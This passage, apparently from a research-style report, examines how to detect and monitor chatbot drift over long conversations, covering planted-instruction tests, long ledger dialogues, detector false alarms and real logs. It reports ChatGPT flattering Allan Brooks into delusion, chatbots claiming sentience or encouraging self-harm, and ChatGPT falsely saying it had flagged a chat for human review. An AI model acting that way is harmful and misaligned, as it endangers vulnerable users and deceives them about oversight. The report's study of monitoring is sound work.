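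In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When the researchers made 20 of the measurements informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier. However, the method needs a lot of data. Even with a budget of one unit, the proof requires about 1.1 million held-out cases to guarantee that 20 answers are all within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. The simulation used looser settings that worked with 10,000 cases but lack this guarantee. Few builders have even 10,000 labelled conversations. The related method in *The Generic Holdout* (2018) covers a wider range of hypotheses and is used to confirm findings before publication.

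Any builder can run two checks that take less work. The first is to shuffle the labels "drifted" and "normal" among the conversations and repeat the whole automatic part of the design. If the average AUC over many shuffles is clearly above 0.5, there is leakage. Random numbers revealed the flaw in the brain-scan analysis in the same way. The second is to fill in Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet, which has 21 questions that ask researchers to explain why each type of leakage is absent from their work. The sheet relies on honest and careful answers, but a builder who has to write down where the threshold came from may notice the problem before a reader does.

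### When real drift is too rare to hold data back

A builder may object that these remedies require too much data. If a company has found only ten real conversations with serious drift, setting some aside leaves very few to learn from.

The fewer drifted cases there are, the more misleading it is to tune on them. With five drifted and 1,000 normal conversations, the best of 20 useless measures has an expected AUC of about 0.74. With a single drifted conversation, the AUC of a useless measure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of 20 has an expected AUC of 20/21, or about 0.95. The large number of normal conversations hardly helps, because the uncertainty comes from the few drifted ones.

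Much of the work does not need drifted conversations. The builder can set the threshold and measure the false-alarm rate on stationary ones, which are plentiful. Many anomaly detectors also learn only from normal data, as Kim, Choi and colleagues note, so all the rare anomalies can go into the test set. For one water system in their study, seven days of normal operation supplied the training data, and 41 attacks staged over the next four days served as the test. For a chatbot, the builder can design the detector on examples from self-play and on conversations with planted changes, and save the ten real cases for the final test.

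Even if all ten cases are kept for testing, they give only an imprecise estimate of the detection rate. If the detector catches eight of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. If the builder had used five for design and the detector caught four of the other five, the interval would run from 28% to 99%. Tuning on all ten and reporting ten out of ten would look far better, but it would not give a more precise estimate of how often the detector catches new drifted conversations.

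## Tests with a change planted at a known turn

In a recorded chat, nobody can be certain when drift began, and LLM judges often disagree about single turns. A builder can avoid this problem by planting a change at a known turn. For example, a chatbot behaves normally until turn 40 and then receives a hidden instruction to end every reply with a remark about lighthouses. An alarm before turn 40 is false, an alarm at turn 46 has a delay of six turns, and no alarm at all is a miss. The same conversation without the instruction serves as a matched control.

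This certainty makes the test somewhat less realistic. A hidden instruction changes behaviour at once, while real drift may build up over many replies without any instruction. The builder also decides what to plant and how strong to make it, so the detection rate depends on those choices and does not show how often users meet such drift. In the worst case, the builder plants exactly what the detector measures. For example, a program that counts the word "lighthouse" would get a perfect score on the test above.

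### Forking a conversation

Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DialFork*, planted changes in customer-service conversations. Two copies of Gemma 4 31B held 2,134 normal conversations, in which one played the customer and the other an assistant with a fixed procedure to follow, such as the steps for booking a flat viewing. The researchers then reran each conversation with the same random seed, which reproduces the opening almost word for word, and inserted a hidden instruction just before a chosen turn. It told the assistant to follow the wrong procedure, to skip or repeat steps, to pursue another goal, or to adopt a disruptive habit such as confirming every detail. In a conversation with *T* assistant turns, the four forks begin at turns

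*t*ₖ = 1 + round((*k* − 1)*T*/4), for *k* = 1 to 4.

With eight assistant turns, these are turns 1, 3, 5 and 7.

A planted change starts at the intended turn only if the model follows the instruction immediately. To check this, thirty people marked where the change started in 428 conversations. Their mark matched the intended turn in 67% of cases and fell within one assistant turn of it in 77%. When the model follows the instruction late, the detector's measured delay is too long.

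Forks also give a known ranking, because an early fork changes more of the conversation than a late one. A good drift score should put the four versions of a conversation in the right order. Burdisso and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which for four versions is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by six. Comparing a single embedding of each whole conversation gave a τ of 0.52 to 0.75, depending on the embedding program. Matching each turn with the most similar turn in the other version gave 0.81 to 0.85. But just counting the opening turns that two versions share word for word gave 0.68. The versions share those turns because of how the researchers built the test, and real chats have no equivalent, so the count is a useful check on how much of a score comes from the planting.

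To raise alarms at individual turns, the researchers grouped similar turns into clusters and learned from normal conversations how likely each cluster is to follow the two before it. The detector raises an alarm at the first very unlikely step. They set the threshold so that about 5% of these normal conversations would trigger an alarm, but different versions of the detector raised false alarms in 12 to 16% of separate test conversations. This is probably because the detector had learned its probabilities from the same conversations used to set the threshold, which made them look less surprising than new ones. Setting the threshold on separate conversations would remove this error.

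The detectors flagged 93 to 95% of the altered conversations, on average about two turns away from the fork. The percentage is somewhat inflated because it also counts alarms raised before the fork. The altered conversations were also longer, averaging 21 turns compared with 16, which gave the detectors more chances to raise an alarm. A quarter of the forks begin at the assistant's first turn, so those conversations have no normal assistant turns to drift from.

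The detectors were least accurate at locating the start of disruptive habits, missing it by about four turns, compared with one or two for the other changes. A habit such as occasionally confirming a detail resembles gradual drift more than a sudden switch to the wrong procedure does, so the four-turn error is probably the better estimate of accuracy in real use.

LLMs that read the whole conversation did worse than these simple detectors. The LLMs flagged 72 to 83% of the altered conversations and 10 to 30% of the normal ones. When they also received the correct procedure, they found at least 93% of the changes, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 17 to 82%.

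Such a test would be stricter if it also inserted a harmless instruction into some normal conversations, to show whether the detector reacts to any inserted text. Choosing the turn for the planted change at random, instead of at fixed quarters of the conversation, would stop a detector from doing well by learning where changes usually begin.

### A hundred turns with exact answers

A builder can also change the difficulty of the task and leave the chatbot unchanged, as Ali Şenol of Tarsus University did in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (November 2026).

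His first study measured how a model's own earlier replies affect its accuracy in short conversations. Three models received 48 maths problems, each split into four to nine pieces, once with their earlier replies in the context and once with only the user's messages. Keeping the replies lowered the share of correct final answers from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout fell from 96% to 85%, which could be due to chance. When its replies were kept, Mistral often continued to request more information after it had received everything. These results are consistent with the experiment that replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged".

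The second study used 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project deadlines. For example, the user might say at turn 7 that warehouse B, which had none of a part, has received 40 crates of it. At turn 8 the user says that 15 of those crates have gone to warehouse A and asks how many B now holds. A program records the same changes and computes the answer, 25, so every reply can be checked against a known answer without a judge.

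A task that a model always or never solves cannot reveal a change, so Şenol set the difficulty separately for each model. He tried out single questions at 12 levels of difficulty and chose an easy range, where the model was right 75 to 92% of the time, a medium range and a hard range, where it was right 35 to 65% of the time. Some dialogues were stationary, meaning easy throughout or hard throughout. The others followed one of three schedules:

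- from easy to medium at turn 34 and to hard at turn 68
- from easy to hard at turn 51
- from easy to hard at turn 34 and back to easy at turn 67

GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B were each tested on 30 dialogues, six for each of the two stationary versions and three schedules. Each dialogue ran in two forms. The model received the full history in one form, and only the newest message and a verified summary in the other. The program computed this summary, which gave the correct state of the ledger.

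Şenol fixed the design, sample and prompts before the main run. He fixed the analysis when 25,039 of the 54,000 planned model calls were complete, but before he computed any results from them. He had already seen GPT-4o-mini's results with the summary, so he excluded that model from the main test of whether the summary helps. This is weaker than fixing everything at the start, but it kept him from choosing the main analysis by its outcome.

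### Accuracy fell while the replies became more alike

With the full history, all three models went from about 60% correct answers to about 10%. Most of the fall happened within 20 turns.

| Share of correct answers | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, turns 1–5 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Full history, turns 6–20 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Full history, turns 21–100 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
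| The same, stationary easy dialogues only | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Verified summary, turns 21–100 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The summary row covers all five kinds of dialogue. In the stationary easy dialogues, accuracy with the summary was 0.82 to 0.86 over the same turns, so the questions had not become too hard. With the summary, accuracy also fell when the questions became harder and recovered when they became easy again, which never happened with the full history.

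Only the difficulty of the questions stayed constant during these dialogues. At turn 80, a model with the full history has more to do, because it must track 80 turns of deliveries and transfers. Errors may also accumulate. If each turn carried an 11% chance of a mistake that the model never corrects, the chance of a right answer after 20 turns would be 0.89²⁰, or about 10%, even if the model worked the same way throughout. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because the summary shortens the context, supplies the correct state and removes old errors at the same time.

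A chatbot's operator normally has no answer key, so Şenol also tested measures that don't need one. He took them from *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), an earlier paper he wrote with two colleagues. Consistency is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree. Stability is the similarity in wording between the repeated lines of reasoning, measured with BERTScore. Coherence is 1 minus the average probability that a reasoning step contradicts the one before it.

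For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, while stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Coherence (0.54 to 0.47) and consistency (0.79 to 0.64) fell far less than accuracy. Consistency rose between turns 6 and 15, when accuracy halved.

This can happen in the warehouse example if the model forgets the transfer and answers "40 crates" three times in nearly the same words. The answers are consistent with each other, but all are wrong. A detector that flags only drops in stability would miss the error. One that also flags rises would raise an alarm, but more uniform replies can be harmless, so the alarm would not show that the answers were wrong.

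The three measures predicted failure no better on the short maths problems. Before the final turn, none had a correlation with eventual failure larger than 0.05 in either direction, after controlling for model, turn, information revealed and context length. Consistency could be measured in only 29 of the 48 tasks, so a weak link remains possible.

Şenol also compared the two runs of each problem directly. At each turn before the last, he noted whether the run without earlier replies already attempted an answer while the run with them still asked for more information. The share of turns with this gap predicted the same gap at the final turn with an AUC of 0.63. The most recent of these turns alone did slightly better, at 0.67, so the measure detected a lag that had already appeared but did not predict a new one.

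### Alarms that were late, missing or false

With the full history, the detectors had no normal period to learn from, much as in the coding sessions where the shift came early. The stationary dialogues collapsed too, so most settings had no usable threshold on accuracy. Detectors on the other measures found at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

The dialogues with the verified summary were a fairer test of the detectors because only the scheduled changes remained. Even so, the rules that Şenol had developed on GPT-4o-mini failed on Llama and Gemma, each of which had 18 dialogues with a scheduled change and 12 stationary ones. A CUSUM on average accuracy detected the change in 6 of the 18 dialogues with Llama and 1 with Gemma. The coherence rule mentioned earlier, which raised false alarms in half of Llama's stationary dialogues, raised an alarm in 16 of Gemma's 18 changed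 dialogues and 3 of its 12 stationary ones.

The coherence rule failed for different reasons on the two models. On Llama, it fired in 61% of changed dialogues and 50% of stationary ones, which is hardly better than guessing. On Gemma, it fired in 89% of changed dialogues and 25% of stationary ones. That gap is very unlikely to be chance, so coherence carried information about the change, but the threshold from GPT-4o-mini was far too sensitive. A new threshold might make the rule usable on Gemma but not on Llama.

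Part of the monitor's weakness came from its design. It averaged the last 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but two of the schedules first changed at turn 34. Even at turn 40, only seven of the 20 turns in the window came after that change, so a fall of 0.3 in accuracy would have lowered the average by only about 0.1 (0.3 × 7/20). ADWIN raised no alarms because of the coding error described earlier. Correcting the error and repeating the affected analyses did not change the conclusions.

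After seeing these problems, Şenol tried a CUSUM that uses each turn's value directly and takes turns 1 to 30 as its baseline. He tested it on artificial data with a shift at turn 31. By turn 33 it had detected 45% of shifts of 0.3 and nearly all shifts of 0.5, while the original monitor could not yet have detected any.

On the real dialogues with the summary, this version, when run on accuracy, detected the change in 13 to 15 of 18 dialogues per model. It raised no false alarms in GPT-4o-mini's 12 stationary dialogues, but its threshold was set using that model's data. With the same threshold, it raised false alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 stationary dialogues. The CUSUM on coherence raised at most one false alarm per model, but it detected only 5 changes with GPT-4o-mini, 5 with Llama and 8 with Gemma. In the 14 dialogues where both CUSUMs raised an alarm, the coherence alarm came first in only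 4. On Llama, it typically came 27 turns after the accuracy alarm, too late to serve as an early warning.

### A threshold that worked only at home

A threshold can also fail on the model whose replies were used to set it, if the tasks change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-similarity safety filter for AI agents. Its threshold flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol, which would support a false-alarm rate below 1.6% if new replies resembled the old ones. But with new request templates and source documents in new formats, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from Luna (8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (36%).

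The stricter threshold also reduced the number of genuine cases caught for Luna from 11 of 19 to 1. The filter had raised no false alarms in an earlier test that reused the calibration templates, so the problem would have gone unnoticed in that test. The new test changed both the requests and the source formats, so its results don't show which change mattered.

### Pooling six dialogues

Some of the failures in the 100-turn dialogues were predictable because the scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3. In simulations of a single dialogue, Şenol's detectors had an 80% chance of detecting a change within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 0.5. This agrees with the formula for the smallest detectable drop. A builder who runs such a simulation first can avoid a test that almost no detector could pass.

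Averaging six dialogues at each turn lowered the smallest detectable drop to 0.2 in the simulations, and averaging 18 lowered it to 0.1. On the real dialogues, a CUSUM on the average accuracy across six dialogues detected all three schedules for both Llama and Gemma.

The false-alarm rates are much less certain. Each model's twelve stationary dialogues make only two groups of six. Neither of Llama's groups set off an alarm, but one of Gemma's did. As calculated earlier, two groups without an alarm are consistent with a true rate as high as 78%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 groups without an alarm, or 354 stationary dialogues of 100 turns for each model.

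Pooling is also easier here than it would be in practice, because the change was planted at the same turn in all six dialogues. Real users' chats would drift at different turns, if at all, so averaging them would blur the change. This CUSUM is computed from accuracy, which an operator cannot measure without an answer key.

### How far the collapse applies to newer models

GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3 70B date from 2024 and Gemma 3 12B from 2025, so all three are well behind the models of late 2026. Şenol tried the stronger Gemma 4 31B, but it answered too many of even the hardest questions correctly for the design to work. A current model might therefore keep its ledger correct for much longer than 20 turns. The problem has probably not disappeared, because newer models still lose some accuracy when information arrives in pieces, but the fall from 0.6 to 0.1 is not a reliable estimate for today's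 chatbots.

The tasks also limit the result. Keeping a ledger has one right answer per turn and every forgotten detail lowers the score, unlike in a conversation about a novel. Only GPT-4o-mini had a complete set of the repeated samples used for the stability and consistency figures. The long dialogues were not tested with the model's replies removed and the user's messages kept, so it is unknown how much the replies contributed to the collapse.

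The finding about monitoring is likely to hold for stronger models too, because their answers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Only new tests can show how often a strong model settles on a wrong state and keeps repeating it.

### A score that can only rise

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes the Intent Drift Score for conversations that gradually drift from the user's goal. The score combines measures of meaning, structure and timing, and never falls as a conversation gets longer. The abstract reports that it correlates above 0.82 with human ratings and detects drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with a reference text.

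The turn number is an obvious baseline for a score that never falls. If people give later turns higher ratings for drift, any rising number will correlate with their ratings, including a plain count of turns. Comparing conversations of equal length at the same turn would remove this effect. Like repetition across turns, the score also needs a separate threshold for each turn.

Earlier detection is meaningful only at an equal false-alarm rate, because lowering any detector's threshold makes it trigger sooner. The abstract includes no false-alarm rate and no mention of a held-out test. BLEU and ROUGE are also weak baselines, since researchers designed them to grade translations and summaries. A CUSUM on an embedding distance would be a stronger baseline.

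### Does drift level off?

The collapse in the 100-turn dialogues seems to contradict *Drift No More?*, in which Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at a stable level. Their measure of distance from GPT-4.1 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*ₜ = Σ *q*ₜ(*y*) ln(*q*ₜ(*y*) / *p*ₜ(*y*)),

where *q*ₜ(*y*) and *p*ₜ(*y*) are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 assign to output *y*. If there were only two possible words, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the tested model and 0.5 each for GPT-4.1, the divergence would be 0.37.

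One test deliberately pressured a model to drift. For eight turns, the model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone, then a personal anecdote, and so on. The system prompt made the original rules mandatory, so doing what the user asked counted as drift, although many users would see it as good service. In the other test, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B showed no runaway growth in divergence.

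To show that something pulls the divergence back, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to its changes:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ.

A negative *b* does not require a restoring force, although they interpret it as one and −*a*/*b* as the level at which the divergence settles. If the divergence at each turn is an independent random draw around a fixed level, a high value is usually followed by a lower one, and *b* is about −1. For Llama 70B, *b* was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them.

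This fit could also miss a slow rise. If the divergence grew by 0.5 at every turn and varied randomly with a standard deviation of 4, which is close to the scatter for Llama 70B, *b* would still be about −0.94 over eight turns. For Llama 8B with reminders, *b* was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that each deviation from the stable level would be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the divergence would never settle. Eight turns provide only seven turn-to-turn changes, too few for a firm conclusion either way.

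The evidence for reminders is better but mixed. In the customer conversations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12%. Scores from an LLM judge, OpenAI's o1, rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. The judge had GPT-4.1's reply next to the one it was scoring, so both measures favour replies that resemble GPT-4.1's and are not independent. In the rewriting task, the estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 70B, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

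The paper's numbers are also too inconsistent to set a detector's threshold, and the paper doesn't explain why they vary. Llama 8B has a divergence of 5.8 and a judge score of 2.8 in one table, but 0.42 and 4.1 in another. GPT-4.1 is a natural control because it should have no divergence from itself, but the paper reports its self-divergence as below 0.05 in one place and estimates a stable level of 1.8 in another.

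A level divergence does not rule out a collapse in accuracy. In Şenol's dialogues, accuracy also levelled off after about 20 turns, at 10%. A reference model helps only if it stays reliable over the whole conversation. The accuracy curves of Şenol's three models were almost identical, so a detector that used one of them as the reference for another might have found little change while both gave wrong answers.

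*AMEL* (2026) gives some independent support for levelling off. It asked models for yes-or-no verdicts after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, 90% of which had gone the same way. The resulting bias did not grow with the number of earlier verdicts, which *AMEL* describes as consistent with a stable level. However, the shortest history tested was five verdicts, so the result fits equally well with a shift that was complete by then.

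The simulated student with ADHD, by contrast, was still losing its role after 28 messages. The two studies measured different things, which may partly explain the contrast. Leins and colleagues suggest that a shop or airline conversation keeps reminding the simulated customer of the goal, while a chat about the school day does not remind the student of the role. They did not test this explanation.

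Reminders helped the student as well, but did not stop the drift. From the second rating on, repeating the full role description slowed the decline by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder by 22 to 27%. Each reminder was in the context for only one reply. With the fixed schedule, the symptom score changed by less than one point on average in stretches with a reminder, but fell by about five points in stretches without one. A short test that ends just after a reminder could therefore make the effect look more lasting than it is.

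In a third method, another model compared the student's latest ratings on the 18 symptoms with its first ones and wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had faded. This slowed the decline by 87%. But the same judges measured success on the same 18 symptoms, so the student may have become more convincing or may only have displayed the listed symptoms more often. Ratings on a different questionnaire would help to distinguish the two.

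For the other two kinds of reminder, Leins and colleagues also tested whether timing reminders with a detector works better than using a fixed schedule. They found no overall advantage. The detector's threshold was so low that it typically triggered reminders at four or five of the five opportunities in each conversation, which made it almost equivalent to a schedule. The fixed schedule always gave three reminders. A fairer comparison would calibrate the threshold on conversations in which the role holds steady and give both methods the same number of reminders.

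## What records of real use show

Records of real use contain genuine harm, unlike planted changes. But researchers tend to see only conversations chosen because they went wrong.

### Allan Brooks and the classifiers

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could bring down the internet. Adler (2025), a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcript of more than a million words in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He describes how ChatGPT built up Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands.

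Adler ran some of the classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 to study the emotional well-being of ChatGPT's users. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* (Landymore) quotes Adler's conclusion that "the concerning signs were there" for anyone at OpenAI who used the company's own tools.

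The classifiers clearly respond to a conversation like this one. But the published figures include no ordinary conversations for comparison, so they don't show whether the classifiers would have picked this one out from millions of others. An alarm based on the agreement label would be nearly useless if the label also applied to 80% of ChatGPT's messages to people planning birthday parties, whose plans are usually fine, but excellent if it applied to only 5% of them.

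Catching one case is also weak evidence of the detection rate. A detector that catches only one spiral in 20 has a 5% chance of catching the one it is tested on, so one success out of one is compatible with any detection rate above 5% (at 95% confidence). Testing it on more messages from the same episode does not change this.

A high rate of agreement also does not amount to drift. If ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks just as often in the first hour, it would have been flattering him from the start. A plot of the rate by turn would show whether it rose, and Brooks's older chats could supply a baseline. His *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI states that he had used ChatGPT for emails and work tasks for nearly two years before the episode. But OpenAI changed its models during those years, and the update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users came out the month before the episode. Chats from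 the same weeks would be a better comparison, especially long ones with other people who were excited about their own ideas.

When Brooks realised that his discovery was worthless, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter, and later that the conversation was "marked for human review". Neither claim was true, because OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a review and has no access to automatic flags on a conversation. An alarm therefore has to reach people without relying on what the chatbot writes. Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT calls him.

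### Nineteen users in delusional spirals

A delusional spiral is a series of conversations in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot encourages them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had been through one. They wrote 28 labels for behaviours such as the user expressing suicidal thoughts or the chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then used an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each label fitted each message, given the three messages before it.

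| Behaviour | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot flatters or affirms the user (any of six labels) | more than 70% of the chatbot's |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of the chatbot's |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of the chatbot's |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of the user's |

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 560 messages by hand. Average agreement (κ) was 0.566 between the judge and the majority of three human raters, and 0.613 among the raters themselves. Agreement varied widely between labels, however. For the label that marks false claims about the chatbot's abilities, the judge's agreement with people was only 0.08, little better than chance.

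The judge had marked half of the 560 messages as positive, and the other half were chosen at random, ten for each label. If a label applies to one message in 1,000, ten random messages will almost never include a case, so the check hardly measures what the judge missed. The researchers checked the most serious labels more carefully. Two of them read all 81 messages that the judge had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. They also confirmed 82 of 133 messages marked as violent. But they did not search the remaining messages for missed cases, and they note that people may use euphemisms for suicide.

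The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two rates of encouragement, 33.3% and 17%. The 17% may be an error, since 16.7% is the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence.

All these rates describe people who came forward because a chatbot had harmed them. Many belonged to a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, which is why all 19 show delusions. The study cannot show how many users fall into such spirals, or how often the same chatbots flatter people who come to no harm. The researchers developed their labels while reading these users' logs, so the labels may fit other spirals less well. Moore and colleagues therefore say that the labels describe what happened and should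 not be used to classify conversations as delusional.

After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This looks useful for early warning, but the calculation adjusts only for a message's relative position, such as halfway through. If romance tends to develop in conversations that are long for some other reason, any message halfway through those conversations will also have more conversation after it. A detector that used romantic messages to predict length might only be recognising long conversations.

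About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. *DelusionEval* (2026) therefore tested how newer chatbots continued 589 conversation histories from 18 users who reported such spirals. The newer models still showed the behaviours. Because the histories contain the older models' replies, the test measures how a new model continues an existing spiral, which happens more easily than starting one.

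### What OpenAI has said about long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, a chatbot may correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its rules. At the time, ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions, and a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others.

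OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) then presented a plan to pass conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer before answering, and to notify parents if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. In October 2025, the company reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations.

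Some warning signs only become clear across several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes written by a separate model about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. Together with new training, the updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60% or from 60 to 90%. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

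By October 2026, OpenAI's newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These are percentages of responses, not conversations. At a 1% failure rate, 39% of conversations with 50 responses would contain at least one failure if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the share lower.

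In the same month, testers from Common Sense Media, a watchdog organisation, checked whether alarms reach parents. They posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and talked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. The accounts registered to their supposed parents received only a handful of alerts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the missing alerts are not evidence about how well the detector works. Testers could avoid this dispute by having each account first send a message that should clearly trigger an alert, and confirming that the alert arrives.

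None of these announcements gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the systems that trigger the safeguards.

### One drifted conversation in a hundred

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if drift is rare. Suppose 1% of conversations drift, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 conversations, 100 drift and the detector catches 90. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

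In general, if *π* is the share of conversations that drift, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*p* = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The next table keeps the same detector and changes only how common drift is.

| Share of conversations that drift | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.15% | 2.6% |
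| 0.07% | 1.2% |

A builder who tests on equal numbers of drifted and normal conversations will get results like those in the first row, while the staff who handle the alarms may get results like those in the last. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures count users in distress, not drifting chatbots, but they suggest how rare serious cases can be. In a footnote, the company compares detecting such cases to testing for a rare disease.

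If a million conversations a day contained 1% drift, the detector would raise 58,500 alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 4,875 hours every day. For half of the alarms to be right at the same 90% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%. If only 0.07% of conversations drifted, it would have to fall to 0.063%, and demonstrating such a low rate would take about 4,750 stationary conversations without an alarm.

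Adding a second check on flagged conversations is easier than making the first one perfect. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be right. Real checks, however, share some of their mistakes. Moore and colleagues needed many revisions before their judge could distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and two judges in a row may well wrongly flag a novelist's murder scene. Removing a common cause of false alarms, such as the tool notifications that triggered most of the false alarms in *Nautilus Compass*, can help more than adding a second judge.

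### Estimating what the detector missed

Reviewing the alarms shows how many are correct, but not how many drifted conversations the detector missed. To estimate that number, reviewers also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

Take 100,000 conversations with the same detector. It flags 5,850, of which 900 have really drifted, and leaves 94,150 unflagged. Unknown to the builder, 100 of these have drifted too. If reviewers read 2,000 unflagged conversations at random and find two drifted ones, the estimated number of misses is

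94,150 × 2/2,000 ≈ 94,

and the estimated detection rate is 900/(900 + 94), or 91%. Two finds are a thin basis, however. The 95% confidence interval for the misses runs from about 11 to 340, which puts the detection rate anywhere between 73 and 99%.

A smaller sample of 500 conversations can mislead. Reviewers have a 59% chance of finding no drift in it, and that result would still be consistent with up to 560 misses and a detection rate as low as 62%.

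Reviewers can find more misses by reading a larger share of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, provided the estimate accounts for the uneven sampling. If they read one in four of these and one in 90 of the rest, each miss found in the first group stands for four conversations and each in the second for 90. They still need to read some low-scoring conversations, because a detector that measures only repetition would give a low score to a conversation that spirals into talk of saving the world in varied, eloquent language.

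Reviewers' errors can also inflate the estimate of missed drift. If they wrongly judge 0.5% of normal conversations to have drifted, a sample of 2,000 will contain about ten false positives beside the two real cases, and the estimated number of misses will be about six times what it should be. Such errors are plausible, since even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77% of the time. Two people should therefore read every conversation judged to have drifted, as was done for the suicidal messages in the log study.

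Privacy rules out the simplest version of this method, in which employees read random conversations in full without the users' consent. Nearly all the users have given no sign of trouble, so the company has little reason to intrude on them. It can ask for volunteers, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Three of the 19 users in the log study felt that someone was watching them, and people with that fear would be unlikely to volunteer. The company can also have a different program read the sample and report only totals, though that program may miss the same cases as the detector.

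Privacy also limits outside checks. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from the logs and will not release them in full, so other builders can use their labels and software but cannot test a new detector on the same conversations. The researchers suggest that companies share anonymised cases with independent researchers through secure repositories, including borderline cases that led to no reported harm. The borderline cases would provide some of the comparison that the Brooks transcript lacks.

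### Showing drift to the user

Only the person in the conversation can see an alarm about it without invading someone else's privacy. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested whether people judge a chatbot better if they can see signals from inside the model while they talk to it.

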